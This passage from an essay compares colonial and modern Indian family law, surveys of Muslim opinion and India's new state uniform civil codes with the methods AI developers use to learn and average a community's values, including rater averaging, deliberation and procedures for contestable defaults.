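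The digest also implied that Hindus had one law. *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India* cites research showing that early Indian societies had no uniform code until at least the twelfth century. The Sanskrit treatises themselves recognise the "laws of regions", and in many places people followed custom instead of scripture.

For Muslims, judges relied heavily on the Hedaya, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual translated into English from a Persian version, and on an 1825 handbook by a British official, William Macnaghten. In 1864 the government abolished the posts of the Hindu and Muslim scholars who advised the courts, leaving judges with only translated books and earlier judgments. Scholars could have changed their advice as practice changed, but later courts had to follow precedent. In 1868 the Privy Council in London held that clear proof of custom outweighed the written text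 of Hindu law, but the text still applied unless someone proved a custom.

The law on widows shows how this could harm people. Many lower castes had always let widows remarry. The Act of 1856, which let all Hindu widows do so, also took away a remarrying widow's rights in her late husband's property. Several High Courts applied this penalty even to women whose castes had never forbidden remarriage, although the Allahabad High Court refused.

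Some historians think this account gives too much weight to books and codes. Chatterjee (2014) describes Ali Ibrahim Khan, a British-appointed magistrate in Banaras in the 1780s, who systematically took local custom into account. Lhost, in *Between Community and Qānūn*, follows the work of Islamic judges and legal scholars and argues that bureaucratic procedure also reshaped Islamic law. Local practice clearly survived, but it had less influence on the higher courts, whose judgments bound the lower ones.

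Asking people about their customs also did not guarantee a fair description. In Punjab, officials recorded custom village by village, but they mostly asked the men who headed landowning families, who reported that daughters did not inherit land.

### Who speaks for Indian Muslims

The best-known group claiming to speak for Indian Muslims is the All India Muslim Personal Law Board, which religious leaders formed in 1973. In Open's *Trapped by Triple Talaq*, a Board member, S. Q. R. Ilyas, called it an "apex body" that includes every school of thought. Noorjehan Safia Niaz, who co-founded a rival women's organisation, called it "an NGO like any other". Both descriptions are partly right. The Board brings together scholars who disagree about a great deal, but no statute gives it authority over Muslims, and Muslims do not elect it.

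The Board's official position also hid disagreement among its members. Ilyas and another member, Kamal Faruqui, told Open that they did not favour instant triple talaq. Faruqui considered it valid but punishable. Ilyas explained that Hanafi scholars accept it as final, while some other schools count three utterances in one sitting as one. A Board spokesman had nevertheless ruled out any rethink, and the Board later defended the practice in the Supreme Court.

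Niaz's organisation, the Bharatiya Muslim Mahila Andolan (Indian Muslim Women's Movement), began in 2007. It argues from the Quran as well as the constitution and runs sharia forums in which women hear family disputes. By its own count, it had just over 60,000 members in 2015, in a country with more than 170 million Muslims. In 2005, Shia leaders and a group of Muslim women had each set up their own personal law board.

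Muslim women's groups disagree with one another too. Many that campaigned against instant talaq opposed the 2019 law that made it a crime, but the Andolan supported the law. In the interview *Uniform Civil Code and Muslim Women's Quest for Justice*, Parveen, Sanyal and Soman report that critics accuse the Andolan of being an ally of the BJP, the governing Hindu nationalist party. Zakia Soman, the Andolan's other co-founder, criticises the government in the same interview, saying it is hardly known for its commitment to gender justice. A state or company that consulted only one Muslim women's group would therefore also be taking a side.

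### What two surveys found

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 29,999 Indian adults in person for the survey of religious attitudes that Bajpai cites. Sahgal, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Appendix A*. Field staff picked households by counting from a random starting point and used a device to choose one adult in each. Pew sampled extra areas with many religious minorities, then weighted the answers so that these groups did not count for more than their share of the population. About 86 per cent of the people selected took part.

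*Muslim Women's Views on Muslim Personal Law* (Soman and Niaz, 2018) gives the results of the Andolan's own survey, first published in 2015. The Pew Research Center figures below come from *Nationalism and politics*.

| | Pew | Andolan |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims interviewed | 3,336 men and women across most of India | 4,710 women in ten states |
| Dates | November 2019 to March 2020 | July to December 2013 |
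| Interviewers | Survey staff | Local women activists |
| Divorce | 37% would allow triple talaq (42% of men, 32% of women) and 56% would not | 92.1% wanted a total ban on oral, unilateral divorce |
| Community forums | 74% supported letting Muslims use their own religious courts (76% of men, 71% of women) | 86% wanted community forums to continue, but with legal accountability |

In both surveys, most Muslims wanted to keep community forums and rejected instant divorce. The Board therefore largely agreed with the majority on religious courts but not on divorce. Still, nearly a third of the Muslim women in Pew's survey would have allowed triple talaq, so the Andolan did not speak for all Muslim women either. Non-Muslims were less supportive of the courts, with only 30 per cent of Hindus in favour and 41 per cent opposed.

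The surveys differ more on the size of the majority. Of the Muslim women Pew surveyed, 32 per cent would have allowed triple talaq, so at most 68 per cent opposed it, well below the Andolan's 92 per cent. The Andolan's choice of respondents may explain part of the gap. Soman and Niaz do not describe random selection, and their ten states leave out Uttar Pradesh, which has more Muslims than any other state. Most of the women were poor, with 73 per cent from families that earned less than 50,000 rupees a year. In Pew's survey, 37 per cent of Muslims without a college degree supported triple talaq, compared with 46 per cent of graduates.

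The sponsor's interest may explain more. One stated aim of the Andolan's survey was "to develop evidence in support of codification" of Muslim family law, and its interviewers were activists. A woman interviewed by a campaigner against oral divorce may well guess which answer the campaigner wants.

Pew's questions have weaknesses of their own. Pew Research Center (2021) asked, "Should Muslim men be able to divorce their wives by saying 'Talaq' three times?" This wording could also describe a slower form of divorce, in which the husband says it three times over about three months. Instant talaq was already a crime when Pew asked, so some Muslims may have taken the question to be about whether husbands should go to prison. The question on courts did not specify whether their rulings would be binding or whether a wife could still go to a magistrate.

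Sahgal and colleagues write that a security shutdown kept interviewers out of the Kashmir Valley, so the team moved 480 planned interviews to other Muslim-majority areas. Protests against a citizenship law that favoured non-Muslim migrants delayed fieldwork in Delhi and West Bengal. The John Templeton Foundation, which helped fund the project, says staff consulted local leaders before choosing households. Those consultations made access easier but may have made some residents more guarded.

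Pew's survey is the better guide to how many Muslims hold a view, but the Andolan's is more useful on what happens to women. It reached 525 women who had been through a divorce, and 78 per cent of them said their husbands had divorced them unilaterally. It also found that 95.5 per cent of all its respondents had never heard of the Personal Law Board. The Andolan is a rival of the Board, but even if the true share were much lower, many women would not know the body that claims to represent them.

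Press reports of such surveys can be much less reliable than the surveys. Qantara's headline, *Nearly all India's Muslim women reject "triple talaq" and polygamy*, generalised from 4,710 women to all Muslim women in India. In 2025 the Andolan interviewed 2,508 women, chosen because they were in polygamous marriages. The Pioneer's *New study lifts veil on hidden trauma in Muslim marriages* reported from this that an "overwhelming majority" of married Muslim women in India live in such marriages. The figure was about 2 per cent in the government's family health survey of 2019–21. A model trained on news articles could easily learn the wrong figure.

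### How AI developers learn a group's values

The easiest evidence of a community's values to obtain is the text in a model's training data. It has the same weakness as the Brahmans' digest, because people who write and publish are not a cross-section of a community. Training on local text may not solve the problem. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that language models trained in India still reflected American public opinion more than Indian opinion on questions about values.

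Surveys can record the views of people who never write anything, but only if they include the right questions. *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lanka, notes that researchers mostly use general instruments such as the World Values Survey, and that few countries in the Global South have their own process for surveying values. A developer could not learn from a general question about the importance of religion whether a community thinks a divorced woman should get maintenance after three months.

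Paid raters compare possible answers, which is closer to what a model does. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, raters cannot choose a view that none of the answers contains. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset that attaches demographic profiles to preferred and rejected answers, includes the example of an Indian rice farmer whose government wants him to switch crops because of a drought. The preferred answer encourages him to see the change as a new form of his duty to the nation, and the rejected one tells him to hold steady. If a rater thinks the state should pay for the switch and neither answer mentions this, the data will not record that opinion.

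Deliberation lets participants raise subjects that the researchers missed. *CALMA* (2025) asks communities to name the standards they would use to judge a model, and a pilot with two communities produced priorities that the usual benchmarks lack. But meetings favour people who have the time to attend and the confidence to disagree in front of their neighbours.

### When rank affects the answer

Ghoshal, Brandao and Abu-Salma (2025), in *Value Alignment in the Global South*, argue that all such methods can fail Dalits and Adivasis (India's tribal peoples). They say entrenched hierarchies affect people's ability to work out what they value and to express it. A Dalit labourer may not criticise caste rules in front of his landlord. He may also have adjusted his hopes to what his village allows, so even a private interview would record what he expects rather than what he would choose with more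 options.

Their proposal combines the ideas of B. R. Ambedkar and the economist Amartya Sen on social justice with "thick description", the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's practice of recording both an act and what it means to the people involved. They want India's public AI programmes to write realistic local scenarios and ask marginalised people to respond to them. Asking a woman what should happen when only the upper street's well has water would probably reveal more than asking whether she values equality.

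Anyone who dislikes an answer can misuse this argument by blaming the answer on hierarchy. A developer could dismiss the women who support the ban at Sabarimala, or the Muslim women who would allow triple talaq, as too oppressed to know their own minds. It is safer to change how the interviews are conducted than to discount the answers. Researchers could ask one group in private and a similar group in front of their families. If the answers differ, social pressure is probably affecting them, and the researchers can report both results.

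Hierarchy can also affect the people who build the system. Ghoshal and others later interviewed 18 AI practitioners in India for a 2026 study in Civic and Responsible AI's *AI and the Global South*. They found that workplaces sidelined practitioners from marginalised castes who spoke about correcting past injustice, and that staff often recognised harm but had no authority to act on it. Better interviews would not help much if nobody at the company could use the results.

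### Choosing the questions as well as the answers

People may speak freely and still have no influence over the categories that a researcher uses. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls the result "ontological flattening", in which a system turns a contested local idea into a fixed category, loses the disagreement about it, and gives the people affected no way to revise it. Colonial "Hindu law" fits this description well. A widow could try to prove that her caste had a different custom, but she could not dispute that a single body of Hindu law applied by default.

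Mushkani gives a modern example from a project on public spaces. Residents suggested 634 concepts, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then used majority votes to turn people's judgments into pairs of better and worse images for training. Many comparisons had come out neutral. This could mean the images were equally good, they showed too little, or people disagreed, and a forced choice would hide which of these was true.

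Mushkani's remedy is to give people authority as well as a voice, such as the power to pause a release or a right of appeal to a named person who must respond. Mushkani accepts that every system has to simplify, and objects only when the simplification is undocumented and closed to challenge. The evidence is thin. It consists of 11 expert interviews and three related projects about city streets, and nobody has tested whether the proposed audit improves decisions. The colonial record supports the basic point better than the street projects do.

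The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* similarly proposes that local organisations in India help define good performance before a system is released. It urges companies to build lasting relationships with these organisations instead of just buying labelled data from them, and discusses a woman who asks a chatbot how to find legal help and safety. But the Board and the Andolan are both Indian organisations with local knowledge, and they would mark an answer about divorce very differently. A company would need several partners who disagree, and would still need to hear from people who belong to none of them.

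### A procedure for describing a group

An AI company could start by separating what a school of law teaches, what an organisation says and what members of the community think. Hanafi scholars treat instant talaq as final, the Board defended it in court, and 37 per cent of Muslims in Pew's survey would allow it, but none of this justifies the sentence "Muslims believe in triple talaq".

To learn what members think, the company should interview a random sample with extra women, members of lower castes and followers of small sects, since leaders are least likely to represent them. It should include people whose membership is disputed. The Valsad trustees would leave Goolrokh Gupta out of a survey of Parsis, so the company should report results both with and without women in her position. Interviews should be private, paid and in the respondent's own language. If only a campaigning group can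 reach some of the women, the company could give it half the interviews, chosen at random, and give the rest to a survey firm. A large difference between the two sets would suggest that the interviewers had influenced the answers.

The company should then keep the disagreement in the record instead of reducing it to a majority view. An entry on triple talaq might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
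|---|---|
| Evidence | 3,336 Muslims, interviewed in 2019–20, after Parliament made the practice a crime |
| Result | 56% against, 37% in favour, about 7% without a clear answer |
| Differences | In favour: 42% of men and 32% of women; 58% in the South |
| Organisations | The Board defended it, and the Andolan campaigned against it |
| Weaknesses | No interviews in the Kashmir Valley; the question did not specify a single sitting |

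The company should publish these entries and let any member of the group challenge them, without a leader's support and without making their name public. A named employee would have to reply within a fixed time, say 30 days, and either correct the entry, add the objection to it or reject the objection with reasons. The employee should not presume that the existing text is right, or the company would repeat the mistake that the lower courts made with Dhaiya's heirs. A single objection can show that a survey question was misleading or that a custom varies by district, though it cannot change a survey percentage. Identical letters would count as one argument, however many people sent them. The Board and the Andolan could use the same process, and neither would have a veto.

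Sometimes the model should decline to attribute a view to a group at all:

- The only evidence comes from leaders, scripture or press reports.
- Too few people answered. Sahgal and colleagues had 109 Jains in their sample. Even a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, or about 13 for the women alone if they made up half of it.
- The group is closely divided, in which case the model should describe the division.
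- The user wants to infer what a particular person believes from that person's religion or caste.

An assistant that declines to say what a community thinks can still give the user useful information. Suppose someone asks what Parsis think about women who marry outside the community. Sahgal and colleagues interviewed only 67 people from India's smaller religions and people with no religion combined, so their survey can't show what Parsis think. The assistant can say that it has no reliable figure, explain the Valsad trustees' rule and Gupta's objection to it, and add that Parsis disagree about the rule.

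## Moving a question from community rules to one common code

A legislature can know what each community wants and still decide that one rule should apply to everyone. Article 44 has set that goal for family law since 1950, but governments did little about it for most of that time. Since 2024, four state legislatures have passed uniform civil codes. An AI company does something similar when it takes a behaviour that developers or users could adjust and makes it the same for everyone.

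### A goal without a deadline

In 1947 the sub-committee drafting the fundamental rights considered a right to a uniform civil code. Three members, Minoo Masani, Hansa Mehta and Amrit Kaur, wanted the state to guarantee a code within five or ten years, because they thought separate religious laws kept Indians from becoming one nation. They lost, and the goal went into the Directive Principles without a deadline.

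The Constituent Assembly debated the article on 23 November 1948. Mohamad Ismail, a Muslim member from Madras, proposed that no community should have to give up its personal law. Naziruddin Ahmad proposed that the legislature should first get the community's approval. Ambedkar opposed both. He pointed out that Muslims in the North-West Frontier Province had followed Hindu rules of succession until 1935, so Muslim law had been neither uniform nor beyond the reach of legislation. The Assembly rejected the amendments.

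Ambedkar also tried to reassure the Muslim members. He said a future Parliament could begin with a code that applied only to people who declared they accepted it. The 1937 Shariat Act had used this method for adoption, wills and legacies, which came under Muslim law only if a Muslim signed a declaration.

A common code that starts as voluntary forces nobody, but it does little for people whose relatives decide whether to adopt it. A father who wants his son to inherit twice a daughter's share has no reason to opt in, and his daughters cannot opt in for him. Parliament passed an optional common marriage law, the Special Marriage Act, in 1954, but most couples still marry under their own community's law.

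### Goa and the Law Commission

Goa already had a common code. India kept the Portuguese Civil Code there after taking the territory from Portugal in 1961, as Vision IAS's *Uniform Civil Code (UCC) 2024 Bill Tabled in Uttarakhand Assembly* (2024) notes. Under Goan law, a married couple normally own their property jointly, and a parent can give away only half of an estate by will, so no child loses everything. The code was never completely uniform. A decree of 1880 preserved some Hindu customs, including a man's right to marry again if his wife had no child by the age of 25 or no son by 30. Goa is good evidence that Hindus, Catholics and Muslims can live under one family law, but weaker evidence that a legislature can persuade them to adopt one, since a colonial government imposed the code before most Goans could vote.

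In August 2018 the Law Commission, which advises the central government, concluded that a uniform civil code was neither necessary nor desirable at that stage. It did not think every difference between communities was discriminatory, and it recommended removing the unequal rules from each personal law instead. The next Commission reopened the question in 2023, but states acted before it reached a conclusion.

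### Four state codes

A state law on marriage or succession that conflicts with an Act of Parliament prevails within the state only if the President assents to it, and Parliament can still override it later. Uttarakhand's code received assent in March 2024 and its rules took effect on 27 January 2025, according to Bhandawat and Singh's *Introduction of Uniform Civil Code in Uttarakhand*. IANS's *Gujarat UCC gets President's assent, state moves towards implementation* (2026) dates the assent to 17 September for Gujarat and 29 September for Assam. Madhya Pradesh is further behind. On 30 October, The Sentinel's *Uniform Civil Code* (2026) mentioned only that the state's assembly had passed the Bill in July.

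| | Uttarakhand | Gujarat | Assam | Madhya Pradesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2025 | Assent in September 2026; start date not set when published on 1 October | Assent in September 2026; panel drafting the rules in late October | Passed on 21 July 2026; no assent reported by 30 October |
| More than one spouse | Banned | Banned | Banned, with up to seven years in prison; existing marriages stay valid | Banned, with a prison term |
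| Registering a marriage | Compulsory, including for marriages since 26 March 2010 | Within 60 days; fine of up to 10,000 rupees | Within 60 days; penalty of 10,000 rupees | Compulsory |
| Live-in couples | Must register within a month; up to three months in prison, a fine of up to 10,000 rupees, or both | Must register | Must register; up to three months in prison, or six for some breaches | Must register; up to five years in prison for a married man |
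| Inheritance without a will | Spouse and each child take one share; parents share one | Sons and daughters take equal shares | Sons and daughters take equal shares | Men and women have equal rights |
| Scheduled Tribes | Excluded | Excluded, with groups whose customs Part XXI of the constitution protects | Excluded | Excluded |

The Uttarakhand entries draw on JURIST's *India Uttarakhand becomes first state to implement Uniform Civil Code* (2025), with the penalties taken from Verdictum's *Uttarakhand Gets Uniform Civil Code For Marriage, Divorce, Succession & Live-In Relationship*. For Assam, India Today NE's *Inside the Assam UCC Bill, 2026* (2026) describes the protection for existing marriages, and Ease My Prep's *Assam UCC Bill seeks polygamy ban, registration of live-in relationships* (2026) gives the prison term. Hindustan Times' *After Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam UCC Bills cleared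 by President Murmu* (2026) reports equal property rights for sons and daughters in Gujarat and Assam. Gangajaliwale's *Mandatory Live-In And Marriage Registration, Judicial Divorce, Polygamy Ban* (2026) gives the five-year term in Madhya Pradesh.

The codes do not change wedding ceremonies. Gujarat's code lists the Hindu *saptapadi*, the Muslim *nikah* and the Sikh *anand karaj* among the ways to marry, according to The Hitavada's *President’s nod to Guj UCC* (2026). Divorce changes more, because only a court can now end a marriage under the code. Religious conversion is one of the grounds for divorce, so religion can still affect the outcome of a case even though the code is meant to apply regardless of religion.

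More states are likely to adopt common codes. The Sentinel reported that the central government wants codes by 2029 in all 21 states its alliance governs. Maharashtra and Rajasthan have drafting panels, and West Bengal announced a Bill in June 2026.

### The same family in Uttarakhand

Under Uttarakhand's code, the widow, son and two daughters of the man who left 2,880,000 rupees would each inherit 720,000, whatever his religion. Hindu and Parsi law already give them these shares. In a Muslim family, the widow would gain 360,000 rupees compared with Hanafi law, each daughter would gain 90,000 and the son would lose 540,000. A Christian widow would lose 240,000, a quarter of what she gets now, and her three children would gain 80,000 each.

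The code resembles Hindu law less if the dead man's parents are alive. It gives the parents one share to split, so each would get 288,000 and every other heir 576,000. Hindu law would give his mother 576,000 and his father nothing. The Parsi rule, which gives each parent half a child's share, produces the same figures as the code. Bhandawat and Singh note that the code treats ancestral property like anything a person earned, so Hindus also lose a rule of their own.

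The code protects daughters less when there is a will, because it drops the rule that a Muslim can will away only a third of an estate. Under Hanafi law, even if this father left the full third to a charity, each daughter would still inherit 420,000 rupees. In Uttarakhand he can leave his daughters nothing, as a Hindu father can. Goa's code would have served these daughters better, because it protects half of the estate from being willed away.

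The equal shares are therefore only a common default that replaces each community's own. A Muslim father who believes the Quranic shares are binding can write a will that reproduces them. But nobody can sign a document to opt out of the codes' marriage rules on monogamy, registration and divorce in court.

### The case for one code

Unequal inheritance is hard to defend as a private religious matter when a state court enforces it. When two women lose their fathers, a judge may give one of them half of what her brother gets and the other an equal share, because of religions that neither woman chose. A common code ends that difference for people who die without a will. It also spares judges from deciding who belongs to which religion, as they had to in Goolrokh Gupta's case, although a family code would not give her the right to enter the fire temple.

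Women in the majority community can also gain from a common code. If a childless Hindu widow dies without a will, the Hindu Succession Act gives the money she earned to her late husband's heirs before her own parents. Uttarakhand's code puts parents among the first heirs of both women and men. Politicians who present the codes as a way to rescue Muslim women rarely mention this.

Mohan Yadav, the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, argued for his state's Bill on the grounds of equal citizenship. IANS's *MP Assembly passes Uniform Civil Code Bill amid opposition protests* (2026) quotes him as saying that everyone "from Ram to Rahim and Anthony to Akbar" would live under one constitution. In the same debate, according to Free Press Journal's *MP Assembly Passes Historic UCC Bill 2026 Amid Protests And Stormy Debates* (2026), he chanted that only those who speak for Hindu interests will rule the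 country. The slogan doesn't make equal shares unfair, but it gives Muslims a reason to doubt that the Bill's drafters considered their interests equally.

### Whose rules become common

The All India Muslim Personal Law Board objected to Uttarakhand's code over polygamy and inheritance, according to JURIST's *India state passes uniform civil code amid criticism from Muslim community* (2024). Making a will addresses part of the inheritance objection, though a believer must now hire a lawyer to get what the law once provided automatically. No similar option exists for polygamy, and the supporters' best reply is that a husband's second marriage also changes the first wife's life, whether or not she agrees.

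A more difficult objection is that a common rule can be the majority's rule under a neutral name. JURIST reported that Uttarakhand took most of its provisions from secular laws such as the Special Marriage Act, but secular laws can also reflect the majority's norms. In Assam, the legislator Sherman Ali Ahmed tried to delete the last four entries from each list of relatives who may not marry, according to the amendments in the Assam Legislative Assembly's *The Uniform Civil Code, Assam, Bill, 2026* (2026). In the Special Marriage Act, the entries with those numbers are first cousins. Muslim law allows cousins to marry, as do many Hindu communities in the south, but most Hindus in the north would find it shocking. Uttarakhand's code permits such a marriage if the couple's custom allows it and the custom does not offend public policy or morality. Cousins who want to marry must therefore show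 that their custom qualifies, a requirement that couples who follow the northern norm do not face.

The live-in rules did not come from any community's tradition. They let the state punish couples who have chosen not to marry, and they could expose interfaith couples to the relatives they are avoiding. Assam's Bill opened the marriage register to "any person". Another legislator, Akhil Gogoi, proposed opening it only to relatives and making live-in registration voluntary. Restricting the register to relatives might not have helped, since they are often the people a couple fears.

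In *Towards Cul-De-Sac*, Rawat attacks the idea behind a common code, that a nation becomes united by becoming alike. He quotes a member of the Constituent Assembly who opposed tribal autonomy in 1949 because he wanted India's different communities to "vanish". Rawat's argument works well against uniformity as an end in itself, but it is weaker against a particular rule that protects someone. For example, it doesn't justify giving a daughter half as much inheritance as a son.

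The exclusion of Scheduled Tribes is the codes' weakest point. In Uttarakhand it affects only 2.9 per cent of people, according to IAS Parliament's *Uttarakhand Uniform Civil Code*. Madhya Pradesh's code excludes a much larger share, since tribes made up about 21 per cent of the state's population in the 2011 census, compared with less than 7 per cent for Muslims. Polygamy rates do not explain the exclusion. In the government's family health survey of 2019–21, 2.4 per cent of married tribal women said their husbands had another wife, compared with 1.9 per cent of Muslim women and 1.3 per cent of Hindu women.

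Assam said it exempted tribes from its code to preserve their constitutional protections and customs, according to India Today NE's *Assam UCC Bill 2026 standardises marriage laws, makes live-in relationship registration compulsory* (2026). That is a sound legal reason where a district council controls family law. It is much weaker in Madhya Pradesh, where state and national laws apply in Scheduled Areas unless the Governor excludes them. Arif Masood, an opposition legislator there, cited Article 29 on minority cultures and asked for the same exemption for Muslims. The government could answer that tribes are poorer and more isolated, and that outsiders have often taken their land. But these arguments don't explain why equal inheritance would matter less for a tribal daughter than for a Muslim daughter.

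Ending the exclusion of tribal communities would be consistent but might be worse. Dwivedi (2026), in *West Bengal's UCC Push*, reports that these communities fear a code would dilute their customary laws. A group of Assam legislators proposed applying the code to everyone in the state. They also wanted to let a man take a second wife if his first was incurably ill, so equality for tribal women was probably not their main concern.

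### Reforming each law separately

The Law Commission's alternative has a respectable record. Until 2001, a Christian husband could divorce his wife for adultery alone, while a Christian wife had to prove adultery and something else, such as cruelty or desertion. Parliament gave them the same grounds after a long campaign by Christian women. Syrian Christian daughters in part of Kerala used to inherit a quarter of a son's share or 5,000 rupees, whichever was less. Mary Roy, a schoolteacher, challenged this, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that the more generous Indian Succession Act had applied since 1951. Hindu daughters gained equal rights in joint family property in 2005.

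Reforming each community's law separately can fix an unfair rule without changing the rest of that law, so a Christian widow, for example, keeps her one-third share. It also allows a community's own reformers to lead. But it depends on somebody in power caring about each community, and no Act has changed the Muslim inheritance shares since 1937. A Hindu-majority Parliament that rewrote those shares would face the same suspicion as one that passed a common code.

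The courts could change some community rules without a common code. Hindustan Times reported that the Supreme Court has suggested that the petitions against Muslim inheritance rules should wait for its Sabarimala ruling. If that ruling lets judges test personal law against the right to equality, a Muslim daughter in Kerala could win an equal share. If it does not, her rights will depend on which state's law applies to her family. In Uttarakhand, a Muslim daughter already has an equal share unless her father makes a will.

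### Averaged preferences as a common code

An AI company can impose a common rule without formally adopting one. The philosopher LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that training on human feedback mostly fits a model to people's average preferences. LaCroix thinks this method "effectively erases diversity" by smoothing over legitimate differences, even though it sounds democratic.

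Suppose 1,000 raters score two answers to a woman who asks whether she may marry her cousin. Answer A calls such marriages improper and discourages her. Answer B treats the marriage as an ordinary choice and explains the law and the genetic risks. 800 raters come from communities that disapprove, and they rate A 7 out of 10 and B 5. The other 200 come from communities where cousins marry, and they rate A 2 and B 9. The average is 6.0 for A and 5.8 for B, so the company trains the model to prefer A, even though the people most likely to ask the question rated it 2.

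With 250 raters from the second group instead of 200, B would win by 6.0 to 5.75. The rule for every user therefore depends on how the company recruited 50 people, whereas a legislature would at least have to vote on such a rule.

Averaging has a different fault in the inheritance example. A simple average of the four personal laws would give the widow 690,000 rupees, the son 835,000 and each daughter 677,500. No community has used these shares, and they favour the son over his sisters although three of the four laws treat them equally. Uttarakhand's legislators chose their rule, and people can praise or attack that choice, but averaging can extend one group's inequality to everybody without anyone choosing it.

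LaCroix analyses misalignment as a gap between an AI system and its "principals", the people whose goals it should serve. The gap can come from a badly specified objective, people's lack of information about the system, or conflict among the principals. Some principals build, sell or use the system, and others are only affected by it. For example, a father who asks how to divide his estate is a user. His daughters are affected, but nobody asks them to rate the answer, so a model can give an answer that pleases him and still fails them.

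Collecting ratings from more people does not remove the conflict. LaCroix argues that as a system serves more people, the preferences they all share dwindle until only abstractions such as fairness remain. The debate over Article 44 fits this description, because almost everyone in it claims to favour equality. LaCroix also predicts that alignment gets harder as models become more general and their users more diverse. The argument rests on the structure of the problem and on examples, not on experiments.

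Averaging raters' judgments is a choice, as LaCroix accepts. Companies can instead keep each judgment separate or model several groups of raters, but they have commercial reasons to prefer one consistent answer. The comparison with a uniform civil code is also unfair in one respect, because a code is easier to challenge. It has a text, a date and named supporters, so its opponents can propose specific amendments, which nobody can do for a tendency that a model learned from a thousand ratings.

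### When to fix an adjustable behaviour

Some behaviours should still be the same for everyone. LaCroix treats alignment as a continuing process in which affected people can contest decisions, and the state codes suggest what such a process needs. For example, an AI company could require notice, consultation, evidence of harm, written reasons and a review date before it turns a default into a minimum standard for everyone.

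Suppose the mosque federation's assistant by default shows a divorced woman a message that an Indian court may award her support after the waiting period, and developers can switch this message off. The company wants to remove the switch. It could start by asking 400 women to use the assistant, half with the message and half without. If 120 of the 200 without it come away believing that no court can help them, compared with 30 of the 200 with it, the company has evidence of harm. It should then test something milder, such as a link to a legal aid service. If only 35 of 200 women shown the link come away with that mistaken belief, the company has little reason to impose the full message on a developer who objects.

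The company should publish the exact wording before it takes effect. Assam's government introduced its Bill on 25 May and the assembly passed it on 27 May, according to News On AIR's *Assam Assembly passes UCC Bill, becoming third state to adopt legislation* (2026). That was too little time to consider nearly 400 clauses. Assam and Gujarat both allow more time after passage, because each state's government can choose a later start date. A company could similarly give developers 60 days to adapt. It should also give notice of detailed instructions. Gogoi wanted Assam's rules to go to the assembly for public consultation before they became binding, which makes sense because whether a couple breaks the law can depend on a form or a deadline.

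The company should consult the developers who would lose the setting and the people the change is meant to help, here the federation, divorced women who use its service and the lawyers who represent them. It should also publish whom it asked and how. IANS reported that Yadav put support for his code at 76 per cent among Muslim women and 40 per cent among Muslim men, and that one of his ministers said more than a million people had shaped it. Without the questions and the sampling method, such numbers persuade only people who already agree. Masood offered to accept the findings of a select committee, a small group of legislators who would have examined the Bill, but the government refused. In Assam, Rafiqul Islam of the Jamiat Ulama, a Muslim scholars' organisation, made a related complaint that the Bill had passed on numbers and not on consensus, according to Cobrapost's *"Where Is Uniformity?"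 Assam Islamic Body Opposes Uniform Civil Code Bill* (2026).

Requiring consensus would give every developer a veto. It is more realistic to require the company to give reasons for both the rule and any exemptions. If the company lets a tribal council's assistant leave out the message about courts, it has to say why, and the mosque federation can then argue that the same reason applies to its own assistant. The company would have to answer that argument, exempt the federation too, or end the council's exemption. It could also let developers finish current contracts on the old terms, following Assam's treatment of existing polygamous marriages, unless the harm is too serious to wait.

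Serious harm can justify acting before consulting. A company that finds its model writing notices that bar Dalits from wells should stop this the same day. It could then hold the consultation within 90 days and keep the new rule only if the evidence supports it.

Review dates can easily become a formality. India's constitution reserved legislative seats for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes for ten years from 1950, and Parliament has renewed the arrangement every decade since. The renewals may well have been right, but a deadline that everyone expects to be extended gives legislators little reason to reconsider. To avoid this, the company could state in advance what result would change its decision. For example, it might repeat the test with 400 women after a year and restore the developers' switch if those who saw no message were by then almost as well informed as those who did.

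## Deciding hard cases, and with what authority

Even well-written rules sometimes require opposite responses to the same request. India's constitution lets a religious denomination manage its own affairs and also lets the state open temples to everyone, so judges must decide what happens when a temple objects. The Supreme Court has developed methods for such conflicts over more than seventy-five years, and some AI researchers want to borrow them. An AI company can copy these methods fairly easily, but acquiring a court's authority is much harder.

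### Which judges bind which

In 1950 all eight judges of India's Supreme Court heard every case together, according to Bar & Bench's *Power, politics and constitutional adjudication*. The court had grown to 34 judges by 2019 and now usually sits in benches, or panels, of two. Bar & Bench's *Tryst with the Constitution* explains that the court also hears ordinary appeals, so all its judges could not sit on every case. Article 145(3) requires at least five judges for a substantial question about the constitution's meaning. The Chief Justice can convene seven, nine, eleven or, rarely, thirteen judges for important cases. The United States Supreme Court, by contrast, sits as a single body of nine, according to Law and Other Things' *Strength in numbers*.

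A ruling's force depends on how many judges heard the case, not on how many agreed. Supreme Court Observer's *The large and small of it* describes an example that Justice Indira Banerjee gave in 2022. Five judges decide a question unanimously, and seven judges later decide the opposite by four votes to three. Eight of the twelve judges have taken the first view, but the second ruling prevails because it came from the larger bench. This rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it makes clear which ruling lower courts should follow.

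Judges disagree about how readily they should question a larger bench's decision. In 2024, seven judges overruled a five-judge decision on dividing the Scheduled Castes into sub-groups. Justice Bela Trivedi dissented, partly because the three judges who first questioned the old decision had not said what was wrong with it.

A leading statement of these rules comes from a 2004 ruling in a challenge to the Dawoodi Bohra leader's power to expel members. Reformers filed the case in 1986, and it is still undecided forty years later. The five judges in 2004 decided only how large a bench should hear it, and in 2023 another five judges sent it to the nine-judge bench in the Sabarimala reference.

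### Keeping both provisions in force

Judges often try to avoid choosing between two rights by reading the two provisions so that both keep some effect, a method called harmonious construction. The court used it in Devaru, a case about Dalits' entry to a Brahmin temple. If the denomination's right under Article 26 had prevailed, the state's power to open temples would have had no effect at any denominational temple. The judges let the state's power prevail because the denomination could still run the temple and keep some ceremonies to itself.

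The method works best when judges can divide a dispute by time, place or activity. It is less helpful when the only question is whether someone may enter a shrine. It also doesn't determine how much of each right judges should preserve. Trustees who admitted Dalits to a temple for one hour a year could claim that both provisions had some effect, which is why the Devaru judges insisted that public access be substantial.

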